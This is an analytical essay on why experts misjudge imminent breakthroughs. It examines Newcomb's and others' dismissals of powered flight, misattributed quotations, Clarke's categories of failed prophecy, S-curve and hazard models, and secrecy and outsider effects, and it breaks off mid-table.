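# Why domain experts miss imminent breakthroughs: outsiders, secrecy and new methods

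## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Scientists and engineers have several times called a technology impossible, or decades away, shortly before someone made it work, and a few did so after someone already had. One of the best-known cases is "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", an article that the American astronomer and mathematician Simon Newcomb published in the weekly *Independent* on 22 October 1903. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* reproduces a passage in which Newcomb imagined a man in an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second, held up only by its speed, and asked how the man would ever stop. Eight weeks later, on 17 December, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

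Newcomb was more careful than this summary suggests. In an extract from the article in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he compares flight to squaring the circle, a problem that mathematicians had proved unsolvable, but adds, "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion from any past experience." In another, he calls it "quite likely" that the twentieth century will find natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird, though he doubted that inventors could achieve this by invention alone.

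Many people conclude from cases like this that those who know a field best are poor judges of what is about to happen in it. Arthur C. Clarke, the science writer and novelist, stated this as a law in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a chapter that the blog post Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints at length. Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." This is a claim about frequency, but Clarke supported it with anecdotes he picked because the scientists in them had been wrong.

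Three explanations for the mistakes recur. The first is that the breakthrough came from outsiders whom the field did not watch or take seriously. The second is that the people who had the result kept it secret, so everyone else judged from old information. The third is that the inventors used a new method, while the experts extrapolated from the slow progress of an old one.

### The terms

In this report, a breakthrough is a result that meets a goal the field had set itself but not yet reached. A domain expert is someone who works on the problem in question. For powered flight in 1903, the experts included Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, who had built a full-size flying machine; Octave Chanute, an engineer who studied gliders; and the Wrights. Newcomb was not a domain expert in this sense because he did not work on the problem.

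An outsider is someone new to the field by training, by employer or by method. These need to be distinguished because an outsider by training can also be a leading domain expert. The Wrights made and repaired bicycles and had not been to college, so they were outsiders by training. But by the autumn of 1903 they had been gliding for several seasons, and Abbott (1928), in *Relations between Wright Brothers and Smithsonian*, notes that the Smithsonian had given sixteen pages of its annual report for 1902 to a Wright article.

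The incumbent method is the technique that most of a field uses at the time of the forecast. Trend extrapolation is forecasting on the assumption that progress will continue at its past rate. Forecasters who use it usually also assume, without stating it, that the field will keep using the incumbent method.

A dismissal is a recorded statement that something is impossible, is far off, or has not happened although someone says it has. One working machine refutes an unconditional claim that something is impossible, but speakers usually attach conditions. A claim that something is far off is harder to test. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union flew a missile with a longer range in 1957. Clarke counted Bush's testimony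 among the great blunders, but Bush never said how many years he meant, and twelve is arguably many.

In a "reported but not believed" case, the speaker only has to weigh testimony, not make a prediction. *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, by the brothers' authorised biographer Fred Kelly, gives the standard example. In 1904 and 1905 the Wrights flew over a cow pasture outside Dayton, Ohio, next to an electric railway, and passengers kept visiting the *Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing. The paper's former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

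Withholding judgment differs from disbelief. The French journal *L'Aérophile* reported the Kitty Hawk flight in its December 1903 issue (translated in Wright Brothers History, 2025). The press accounts it drew on described the machine landing after five kilometres. Chanute had cabled that the newspaper stories were considerably exaggerated and that details would follow by letter, so the editors announced they would wait before commenting. Chanute was right, since the longest flight that day covered 852 feet, about 260 metres.

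### Who was speaking

Many of the dismissals in the collections come from eminent scientists outside the field in question, whose authority tends to grow in the retelling. A few years after Newcomb's verdict, *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, in Scientific American, called him "an authority who was quoted the world over", though his authority was in astronomy. Speaking outside one's field was common, and even someone who criticized the habit could share it. In *Tesla on Aeroplanes*, a letter to the *New York Times*, the electrical inventor Tesla (1908) called journalists' opinions on subjects outside their training "frequently defective" before giving his own opinion of aeroplanes.

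Newspapers are the remaining group. Their most quoted dismissal is an editorial by the New York Times (1903), *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, published on 9 October, just after Langley's machine dropped off its launching ramp into the Potomac. The editorial supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with none ten thousand. It then multiplied both figures by a thousand, without giving a reason, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics working together might produce a real flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The passage is a joke in a mocking article, and nobody at the paper had estimated how long a flying machine would take.

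The same editorial concedes that Langley and his assistants were "very learned men". Charles Manly, who rode the machine into the river, came up wet and "delightfully confident" that its principle was sound. The effort looked like a waste to "the ordinary man". The domain experts were therefore the optimists, and the newspaper mocked them for it. Citing the ten million years as an expert error reverses these roles, yet people often do something close to that. *The Impossible Flying Machine*, a web page about mistaken scepticism, treats another *Times* editorial, from December 1903, and Newcomb's physics as one body of opinion. Enthusiasts at the time saw the difference. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine comment on the experiment, expresses less regret over the failed flight than over the "adverse newspaper comment" that followed.

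Kelly thought editors got their disbelief from scientists such as Newcomb. Some evidence supports this. Newspapers reported Newcomb's article in the *Independent*, and one digest, *The Prospects for Flying*, sums up his outlook as "very gloomy". But the *Times* editorial came out thirteen days before that article, and the only scientists its writer mentioned were the ones being ridiculed.

### Clarke's two failures

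Clarke sorted failed prophecies into two classes. The blog post *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (Fabius Maximus, 2017) reprints his chapter on the more common one, the failure of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they point to. One of Clarke's examples is J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need a million tons of take-off weight for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, among others, had already published better results.

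In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from everything known but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's clearest example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemical make-up. This was reasonable given the methods astronomers had at the time. They later identified the elements in stars with the spectroscope, which separates starlight into its colours. Clarke found failures of imagination "less blameworthy" because nobody could have been expected to foresee such an instrument.

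The distinction is useful, but Clarke applied it loosely. He classes Newcomb as a failure of nerve because the basic facts of aeronautics were available in the writings of Chanute and others. But he also concedes that Newcomb did not lack imagination and "did not understand that science", and someone who does not understand the facts is not refusing to face them. Campbell, too, seems to have gone wrong because he had not read Goddard, and courage had little to do with it. Clarke's first class therefore mixes people who knew the facts and refused to face them with people who had not looked, and the two groups need quite different remedies.

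A new method can lead to either of Clarke's two failures. If nobody has yet found the method, the expert who overlooks it has failed in imagination, as Comte did. If the method is already in print and experts in the field won't accept what follows from it, they have failed in nerve. The outsider explanation mostly concerns failures of nerve, since it applies when people had the evidence but discounted it because of who offered it. Secrecy fits neither class, because Clarke's scheme leaves out private information, meaning results known to those doing the work but not to other experts. Somebody knows the vital fact, but the forecaster has no access to it, however courageous he is. The most one can ask of an expert in that position is to allow for the chance that someone else is further along.

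### Quotations that nobody said

All this sorting depends on the exact words, and collections of failed predictions are unreliable sources for them. The line people most often attribute to Newcomb, that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source, according to Today in Science History. Another sentence is genuine, but its date is doubtful. In it, Newcomb claims it has been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact can be, that "no possible combination" of known substances, machinery and forces will make a practical flying machine. Clarke presents the sentence as part of the essay that was circulating when the Wrights were fitting their engine. But the wording comes from Newcomb (1906), *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, published more than two years after Kitty Hawk. Newcomb explains in the preface that the chapter combines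 the *Independent* article with material from *McClure's Magazine*.

The physicist Lord Kelvin's doubts about flight have been similarly exaggerated. The University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site quotes him as saying in 1895 that "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists this as a misquotation with no authentic source. Kelvin did write, in a letter of December 1896 declining to join the Aeronautical Society, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". This is a strong dismissal, but it expresses a lack of faith and gives no argument that such flight is impossible.

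Some quotations are fabricated. The best-documented example is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", supposedly said by Charles Duell, commissioner of the US Patent Office, in 1899. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, looked for the source. The TRW Corporation had used the line in magazine advertisements in 1985, and its advertising manager pointed Sass to two books. *The Experts Speak* (1984) gave the sentence as part of Duell's report to President McKinley, but its source note led only to *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), which named no commissioner and cited no document. Sass then read Duell's actual report, in which Duell recorded the growth in patents from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899 and asked Congress to help improve the patent system.

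The story is much older than either book. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found an 1883 version in which an unnamed patent examiner, some forty years earlier, concludes that human inventiveness has run out and resigns to paint portraits. Sass thought the story might have come from a rhetorical remark in the 1843 report of an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, that progress was so fast it seemed to foretell the end of human improvement. The same report goes on to list areas where Ellsworth expected patents to increase. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, traces the attribution to Duell back to 1976 and quotes Duell's 1902 prediction that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look "totally insignificant".

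### Four questions for every case

Before a case can count for or against any of the three explanations, it has to get through these questions.

1. Who spoke? The speaker may be a domain expert, an eminent scientist from another field, or a newspaper. Only the first bears directly on whether domain experts miss breakthroughs.

2. What exactly was the claim? This calls for the original wording and date, with the conditions left in. Newcomb's claim in the 1906 text concerns known materials and known forces, and the same text allows that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, together with some unsuspected force, might change the answer. The Wrights needed neither, so the claim was wrong even with its conditions.

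3. What could the speaker have known? Results can be in print, or in print but obscure, or private, or not yet in existence. The Wrights' gliding work was in the Smithsonian's own report when Newcomb wrote. Their powered flight had not happened.

4. Which explanation accounts for the error? The test is whether the forecast would have come out differently without the supposed cause. Secrecy explains a mistake only if the speaker would have changed position on seeing the hidden results. For the outsider explanation to hold, the same evidence from an established group would have to have been convincing. And a new method is to blame only where the forecast was reasonable for the incumbent one. More than one explanation can pass this test in a given case, and sometimes none does, because the speaker simply had not read the literature.

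## Theory: how a well-informed expert can be surprised

An expert can know everything published about a problem, reason correctly from it and still be badly surprised. This usually happens when the expert extrapolates from a trend, which gives the right date only if the trend keeps its shape and no other method reaches the goal first.

### Trends belong to methods

Engineers often describe the progress of a single technology with an S-curve. Performance rises slowly while they master the basic problems, then quickly as money and researchers arrive, then slowly again as the technology nears a physical limit or firms start to invest elsewhere. In the logistic version, performance at time t is L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and m is the midpoint, at which performance is half of L and growth starts to slow. Well before m, the curve looks exponential, and anyone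 who extends it that way will be too optimistic. Well after m, it looks flat, and someone who extends it may be right about that technology but still underestimate progress toward the goal it serves, because a rival technology with a higher ceiling may be improving quickly.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) recount in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that liquid-crystal computer screens first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, lost the lead for a few years and took it back for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes, and by 2006 it needed a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal monitors.

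The same researchers tested how well such curves forecast. They collected performance records for 25 technologies in six markets, held back the last five years of each and used several models to predict them. When the models used only the performance records, a forecast of no change had a median error of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, lower than an exponential trend of the Moore's law type (0.45) and all three kinds of S-curve (0.27 to 0.31). Only a "step and wait" model, in which performance stands still and then jumps, did better (0.20). For incandescent lamps, the estimated average wait between improvements was nearly twenty years. Someone who says during a wait that little will change soon is therefore usually right, but will miss the next jump if they keep saying it.

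A smooth trend can also hide a succession of methods. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved this for a simple case. If several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, the product grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate until the last midpoint, and then levels off. They applied the idea to the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes half the time. The research organisation METR had found it doubling every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a single S-curve to the same data and got a midpoint in June 2025, which had already passed. In their account, the basic language models had levelled off, training in step-by-step reasoning had kept the total rising, and only new breakthroughs could keep it rising exponentially.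 They offered this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

The levelling-off did not come. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there leads to just under six hours by December 2026, and by then the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even so, the past data can't settle which curve to extend. Extending the curve of one method assumes that no new method will arrive, while extending the overall trend assumes that new methods will keep arriving on time.

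### Why experts stay with the method they have

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that most research is "normal science", which extends and refines an accepted model, or paradigm, and does not aim at novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he compared this work to solving puzzles because the scientist, like someone doing a crossword, expects a reasonable chance of success using familiar methods. Scientists learn commitment to those methods during their training. Kuhn thought science needed this commitment because it makes people study a narrow area in a depth they would otherwise never attempt.

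The drawback is that experts are slow to notice what does not fit their expectations. Kuhn illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards, some of them altered, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people readily named the altered cards as ordinary ones. Even at forty times the exposure needed to recognize ordinary cards, more than a tenth of the altered cards went unidentified. Once people had spotted two or three altered cards, most had little trouble with the rest. Kuhn left open whether the experiment was a metaphor for science or showed the same mental process, and identifying a card is quite different from forecasting a technology.

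Kuhn's theory does suggest a warning sign. Before Copernicus, astronomers kept correcting the Ptolemaic system, and its complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. If failures like this usually come before a new paradigm, experts in a stalled field should consider a change of method more likely, instead of extrapolating and expecting more stalling. (Engineers may have a warning without any failure. The historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where science implies that a working technology will hit a limit.) The sign is unreliable, though. Kuhn conceded that Lavoisier's chemistry and Thomas Young's wave theory of light both appeared before the crisis in their fields had developed far.

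The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that when artificial intelligence researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, this helps at first and then reaches a plateau. He said the breakthrough eventually comes from people who use the general methods of search and learning with far more computation. He thought researchers favor adding human knowledge because their projects last only a few years. Computing power looks roughly constant over that time, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes much cheaper. In chess, most researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a program built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

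Sutton goes further than Kuhn by saying where the new method will come from, which a forecaster could use. But he picked his cases after the fact and did not count the projects that scaled up computation and failed. His computer vision example also makes the contrast less clear, since he notes that modern networks keep convolution, a structure that human designers chose.

### A model of the missing method

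A small model shows how leaving out a new method can distort a forecast. Suppose the incumbent method will reach a goal in exactly ten years, but a new method that would reach it at once may arrive at any time, with a hazard of 0.08 a year. This means that if the new method has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in any short period is 0.08 times the length of that period in years. These numbers, like those in the later models of secrecy and outsiders, are illustrative and do not describe any real field.

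The chance that nothing new arrives for t years is exp(−0.08t). The chance of success within three years is 1 − exp(−0.24), or about 21%, and the chance that the new method arrives before the ten years end is about 55%. The average time to success is 6.9 years. An expert who answers "ten years" has given the latest possible date as if it were the most likely one. If the breakthrough came in the second year, a forecast of "21% within three years" would not have been wrong.

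A constant hazard also means that the time already waited gives no warning that the event is near. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a one comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls each time they are about to roll, even just before the one appears.

Is a constant hazard realistic? Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, looked at 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. They could not reject a constant rate of 0.01 a year, an average wait of a century. This is weak support, because three other distributions fitted about as well, the list probably omits many conjectures that fell quickly, and the number of mathematicians has kept growing. From the same rate they put the chance of a solution to P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, by 2024 at 41%. That seems to count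 from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem, since 0.01 a year over 53 years gives 41%. For a problem still open in 2012, a constant hazard gives only about 11% over the next twelve years. The years already spent earn no credit. (The problem was still open in December 2026.)

A real expert does not know the yearly chance of success and has to estimate it from the field's record. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown chance of success, and lowers the estimate after every failure. With one of his preferred settings, if the chance in the first year is 1 in X, then after n failed years the chance in the next is 1 in X + n. If X is 12, again as an illustration, the chance of success in the first three years is 21%, as before, but after twenty failed years the chance for the next three is about 9%. Some of the pessimism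 of experts in a stalled field is therefore a correct inference from past failures.

Davidson also showed how this learning can mislead. If a field is growing fast, calendar years are a poor measure of how much people have tried, and the next three years may contain more attempts than the last ten. When he counted researchers or computation instead of years, his estimates for human-level AI rose by a factor of two to four, though requiring several separate advances made early success less likely. Calendar years also mislead in Sutton's case, where the new method improves steadily as computing gets cheaper. If the hazard starts at 0.02 and doubles each year, the chance of success is 13% in the first three years and, if there has been no success by then, 67% in the next three. An expert who gives the same answer at both dates is badly wrong at the second, even if no one has produced a visible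 result in between.

### What others know and have not said

This section has so far assumed that the expert knows as much as anyone in the field, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, argued in 2017 that this is rarely true. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the people furthest ahead know, while most experts judge by their own knowledge, which is closer to the average. They also judge difficulty by their current tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole research community had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer, from people whose credentials he did not know, was five years. An expert may therefore think "I don't see how to do this" fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before it, and the thought feels the same in either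 case.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. Two of them eventually answered, tentatively. Yudkowsky concluded that the confident long forecasts were not based on any model. Reluctance to make a public bet in front of rivals would also explain the silence. His argument is also more useful for undermining forecasts than for making them, because a forecast of "perhaps tomorrow, perhaps in decades" can never be proved wrong.

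Experts away from the front do get some evidence, because they can notice that nobody has announced anything. How much this is worth depends on how likely a success would be to stay hidden. Let p be the expert's probability, before considering the silence, that someone has already done it. Let s be the chance that a success would stay hidden until now. Assume for the moment that without a success there is always silence. Then silence happens in two ways, with probability ps if there is a hidden success and 1 − p if there is none, and Bayes' rule gives

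P(done, given silence) = ps / (ps + 1 − p).

With p = 0.10 and s = 0.05, a fair picture of a field where people rush to publish, the probability falls to about 0.6%. With s = 0.9, as in a secret project, it only falls to about 9%. Other illustrative values:

| Probability before considering the silence | s = 0.05 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% | 9% |
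| 50% | 5% | 33% | 47% |

The typical mistake is to judge a closed field by habits learned in an open one. In the middle row, an expert who still assumes s = 0.05 when it has risen to 0.9 will underestimate the chance of a hidden success by a factor of about sixteen. But secrecy is a weaker excuse than people often suppose. An expert who started at 1% will be surprised whatever the value of s, mostly because that starting estimate was so low.

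Groups without a success usually publish partial results and failures, so it is also unrealistic to assume that they say nothing. If they would be silent only 30% of the time, while a success would stay hidden 90% of the time, the 1 − p in the formula becomes 0.3(1 − p), and silence now *raises* the probability from 10% to 25%. Outsiders to the project should therefore take more notice when a field that usually publishes goes quiet.

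Similar arithmetic applies to the Dayton newspapermen who heard about the Wrights' flights and did not believe them. Say an editor thought there was a 1% chance that the flights were real, and that a witness was ten times as likely to report a flight if it had happened as if it had not. One report raises the probability to 9%, so disbelief is still reasonable. Two independent reports raise it to about 50%, and three to about 91%. The editor could then keep disbelieving only by assuming that all the witnesses had made the same mistake, which the editor could have tested by taking a short train trip.

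### Many weak teams

People easily confuse the chance that a given outsider will succeed with the chance that the success will come from an outsider. Suppose a hundred outside teams each have a 1% chance of reaching the goal in some period, and five inside teams each have a 10% chance. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one outside team succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the probability that at least one inside team succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The success is therefore more likely to come from an outsider, even though each inside team is ten times as likely to succeed as each outside team.

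An expert who dismisses each outside team individually will be right, on average, about 99 times in 100. The expert goes wrong by concluding from these judgements that no breakthrough will come from outside.

These chances depend on the number of teams and on their independence. Outsiders often share an idea, and if it is bad they all fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared idea is sound, and that each team has a 10% chance of success if it is and none if it isn't. Each team's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 63% to 10%. Insiders share ideas too, probably more of them, because they have had the same training. In the extreme case, five laboratories that think alike have the same chance as one, so their 41% also falls to 10%. Kuhn noticed that major novelties often emerge from several laboratories at once, and he took this as a sign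 of how strongly a shared tradition prepares the way for them. It also suggests that the laboratories' successes and failures are not independent.

More teams may also mean fewer resources for each. In the 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied, performance improved in smaller steps and after longer waits when more technologies competed in a market. This fits their hypothesis that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. The result is a reason to doubt that a hundred teams are ten times as likely to succeed as ten, although competing products are not quite the same as teams racing to one goal.

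Kuhn thought outsiders had a different advantage. He wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field", because prior practice has not committed them to its rules. In a footnote he admitted that the part about youth was a cliché and badly needed systematic study. His theory also implies that insiders have an advantage, since only someone who knows precisely what to expect can recognise that something has gone wrong. Finding out which effect is larger in practice requires counting cases.

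### When a surprise counts against the forecaster

Suppose a hundred fields all match the model with a hazard of 0.08, and an expert in each correctly says "21% within three years". The goal will be reached within that time in about 21 of them. Someone who collects failed predictions will find those 21 and have no reason to look up the other 79, so the collection will seem to show that experts forecast badly.

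Surprises are still evidence. If a breakthrough comes, an expert who gave it a 21% chance had rated it 21 times as probable as one who gave it 1%, so the event counts heavily against the second expert. If it does not come, the comparison favours the second expert, but only by 99 to 79, so it would take about fourteen cases without a breakthrough to cancel one surprise. This calculation requires probabilities from the experts and a record of the cases in which nothing happened. "Ten years" is not a probability, and it may mean a best guess, a date by which the speaker is nearly certain, or the time the existing method needs if nothing better turns up. An estimate of the last kind can be perfectly accurate even in a year when a better method appears.

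## Historical documents: powered flight

Simon Newcomb gave his reasons for doubting that people would fly in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, so readers can check where his forecast went wrong. He compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine has 2³ = 8 times the volume, and therefore 8 times the weight, but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each pound has half as much wing to hold it up. Newcomb concluded that small machines have the advantage, and that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He saw the same pattern in animals. Most fliers are small insects, and the largest, the condor, reportedly struggles to take off after a large meal. He thought inventors would need a new metal or a new force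 to lift a man.

By October 1903, Newcomb had also asked how a pilot held up only by speed could ever stop. The version in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* illustrates the sort of machine he had in mind with a flat surface ten feet square, tilted very slightly, which could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. Two hundred feet per second is about 136 miles an hour, and a pilot who tried to land a machine of wood and cloth at that speed would probably have wrecked it.

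Newcomb did not combine the two arguments, but they are stronger together. Flying slowly requires large wings, and large machines are too heavy, while a small machine has to fly fast and then cannot land.

### What the cube law leaves out

Engineers calculate lift with the equation L = ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed of the machine through it, S is the wing area and C is the lift coefficient. NASA's *Modern Lift Equation Interactive* explains that C is a single number that covers complicated effects such as the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight.

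Newcomb's cube law compares weight with wing area and leaves out speed. If the design stays the same, weight grows with the cube of the length and wing area with the square, so the square of the speed must grow in proportion to the length. A machine twice as large must fly √2, or about 1.41, times as fast, and one a hundred times as large must fly ten times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed could make up for a small wing, since he wrote that at some speed a plane will bear any weight, but he did not use this when he enlarged his watch-case machine.

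Flying faster takes more power. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so if the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, the power needed per pound also rises by a factor of 1.41 with each doubling of length. This limits size, but the limit depends on the engine, and engines were improving quickly. In September 1901 Octave Chanute told the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago that the lightest steam motors had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. If the engine makes up the same share of total weight and the structure is strong enough, a sixfold gain allows a machine 36 times as long.

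The 1903 Flyer needed a lift coefficient that a curved wing can easily supply. The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* gives a wing area of 510 square feet and a gross weight of 750 pounds. Pima Air & Space Museum's *Wright 1903 Flyer* gives a top speed of 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second. With an air density of 0.00237 slugs per cubic foot (the slug is the unit of mass used with feet and pounds of force), ½ρv²S, the lift at a coefficient of 1, comes to about 1,170 pounds. The wings needed a coefficient of 750 / 1,170, or 0.64. The true airspeed on 17 December may have been higher. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Original* reports that the first flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds against a 27-mile-an-hour wind, which suggests an airspeed of about 34 miles an hour and a coefficient of about 0.5.

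The same equation resolves the landing problem. If the Flyer had carried its 750 pounds on Newcomb's 100 square feet at the same coefficient, it would have needed to fly at about 68 miles an hour. With five times the area, it needed only 30. The high landing speeds that alarmed Newcomb came from his choice of a small, flat, barely tilted wing. He also counted the added resistance from tilting the wing up as a difficulty, although it helps a pilot slow down before touching the ground.

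Engineers could read about safe landings two years before Newcomb wrote that no inventor had even put on paper a successful way of landing. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the lecture that followed Chanute's remarks, Wilbur Wright (1901) reported landing a glider at more than 20 miles an hour while lying face down, without harming himself or the machine. He expected the first powered machines to fly at a speed "not much exceeding 20 miles per hour".

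Newcomb did limit the cube law. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could avoid it by changing the design as the machine grew, and Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that he meant only machines built on the same model. With that reply he conceded most of his argument. In 1901 he had asked for a metal sheet twenty metres square and one millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board. The Wrights were able to use ordinary materials because they adopted a better structure, the bridge truss of light struts and wires that had stiffened Chanute's two-winged glider of 1896.

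### Power or balance

In the 1906 text, Newcomb says the whole problem is to make an aeroplane move through the air at the required speed. Many engineers had thought so too. Chanute recalled that those who looked into flight soon decided the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. By 1901, he believed motors were nearly good enough and stability was the next problem to solve.

Newcomb and Wilbur Wright drew opposite conclusions from the same experiment. In the 1890s Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the automatic machine gun, built a steam-driven machine that rose from its rails. Newcomb noted that Maxim had never followed it up, and took this as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. Wright cited an 8,000-pound machine, evidently the same one, as proof that wings and engines could already lift a man. He said it had failed because nobody could balance or steer it, and that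 once someone solved this problem, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

Langley began with engines and models. According to Scientific American's *Race to the Sky*, his smaller craft flew well, and he then used a government grant to build one large enough to carry a man. Charles Manly, who had made the engine, was the pilot. The large machine had none of the small ones' flying qualities, and at its second launch it dived into the Potomac and nearly drowned Manly. Even if the launch had gone perfectly, he would have had to learn to control the machine during its first flight.

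Newcomb's law fits this programme much better than it fits flight in general, because Langley was enlarging a working model. People have long disagreed about the cause of the failure. An editor at Scientific American later blamed an accident at launch. In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss got the machine to make a few hops over a lake in New York State, but he had rebuilt and modified it first, so the hops are weak evidence about the original.

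The Wrights began with practice. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides before he died after a crash in 1896, but the brothers calculated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years. Lilienthal balanced by swinging his body. American Heritage explains that once such a glider tipped too far, even a large shift of weight could not right it. The Wrights instead twisted the wings, so that one end met the air at a greater angle than the other and gained lift, and they controlled the nose with a small movable surface in front.

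Other specialists had also worked on balance, but Chanute wanted to make it automatic. *Chanute Experiments* describes mechanisms that would shift the wings in a gust, leaving the operator only to steer and land. The Wrights left balancing to the pilot, who therefore had to learn it, and a glider was a cheap and fairly safe way to learn.

Flying full-size gliders showed the Wright brothers that the published data were wrong. They had designed their 1900 and 1901 gliders using Lilienthal's tables and a standard coefficient for air pressure, named after the engineer John Smeaton. The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, about twice as much as Lilienthal's, but produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville that year that men would not fly for fifty years. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, the brothers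 suspected both the tables and the coefficient, and built a wind tunnel to measure the forces themselves.

By the time of the Chicago lecture, Wilbur said that Smeaton's figure of 0.005 was at least 20% too high. NASA derives a modern value of 0.00327 and finds the brothers' experimental value very close to it. The old figure therefore exaggerated lift by about half, even without any error in Lilienthal's tables. A builder who relied on it would have made his wings too small and might have blamed the engine.

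### How far the Wrights were outsiders

The brothers were outsiders by training, and no university or aeronautical institution employed them. But they read widely in the field before building anything, and they combined Lilienthal's gliding with Chanute's truss. Specialists paid attention to them. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission records that Chanute spent a week at their camp in August 1901 and wrote less than three weeks later to invite Wilbur to lecture in Chicago. Chanute told the engineers there that the brothers had attempted things that "neither Lilienthal, nor Pilcher, nor myself dared to do". (Percy Pilcher was an English glider pilot who had died in a crash.) A week after the lecture, Chanute wrote to Wilbur that some of the engineers were reportedly much interested, and asked for the manuscript (Chanute 1901, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*).

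Specialists also gave the Wrights technical help, and they were right about one problem that the brothers misjudged. Chanute lent the camp an experienced investigator, E. C. Huffaker. Huffaker and another visitor, George Spratt, had warned the brothers that at small angles the centre of pressure on a curved wing, the point where the lift effectively acts, might start moving backwards. The Wrights did not believe them at first, although the idea explained why their new glider kept diving. They accepted it only after they flew a single wing as a kite and saw the pull on the cord reverse.

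There is little sign that, before December 1903, experts discounted the Wrights' evidence because of who offered it. Chanute was still cautious, telling the engineers there was "some hope" that people would eventually fly, for limited purposes, without giving a date. Nobody had yet flown a powered machine under control, so a specialist could reasonably doubt that it would happen soon. Newcomb made a more specific mistake when he said that nobody had a solution to a problem, since an engineering society had already printed one.

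### What the public could know after December 1903

After the Wrights flew, doubters were judging a report that flight had happened. How far secrecy excuses their disbelief depends on what others could find out at each date. Most of the dates below come from Kelly and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*.

| Date | What happened | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
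| 18 September 1901 | Wilbur lectures in Chicago; the society prints the text in December | Glider design, method of control, measurements |
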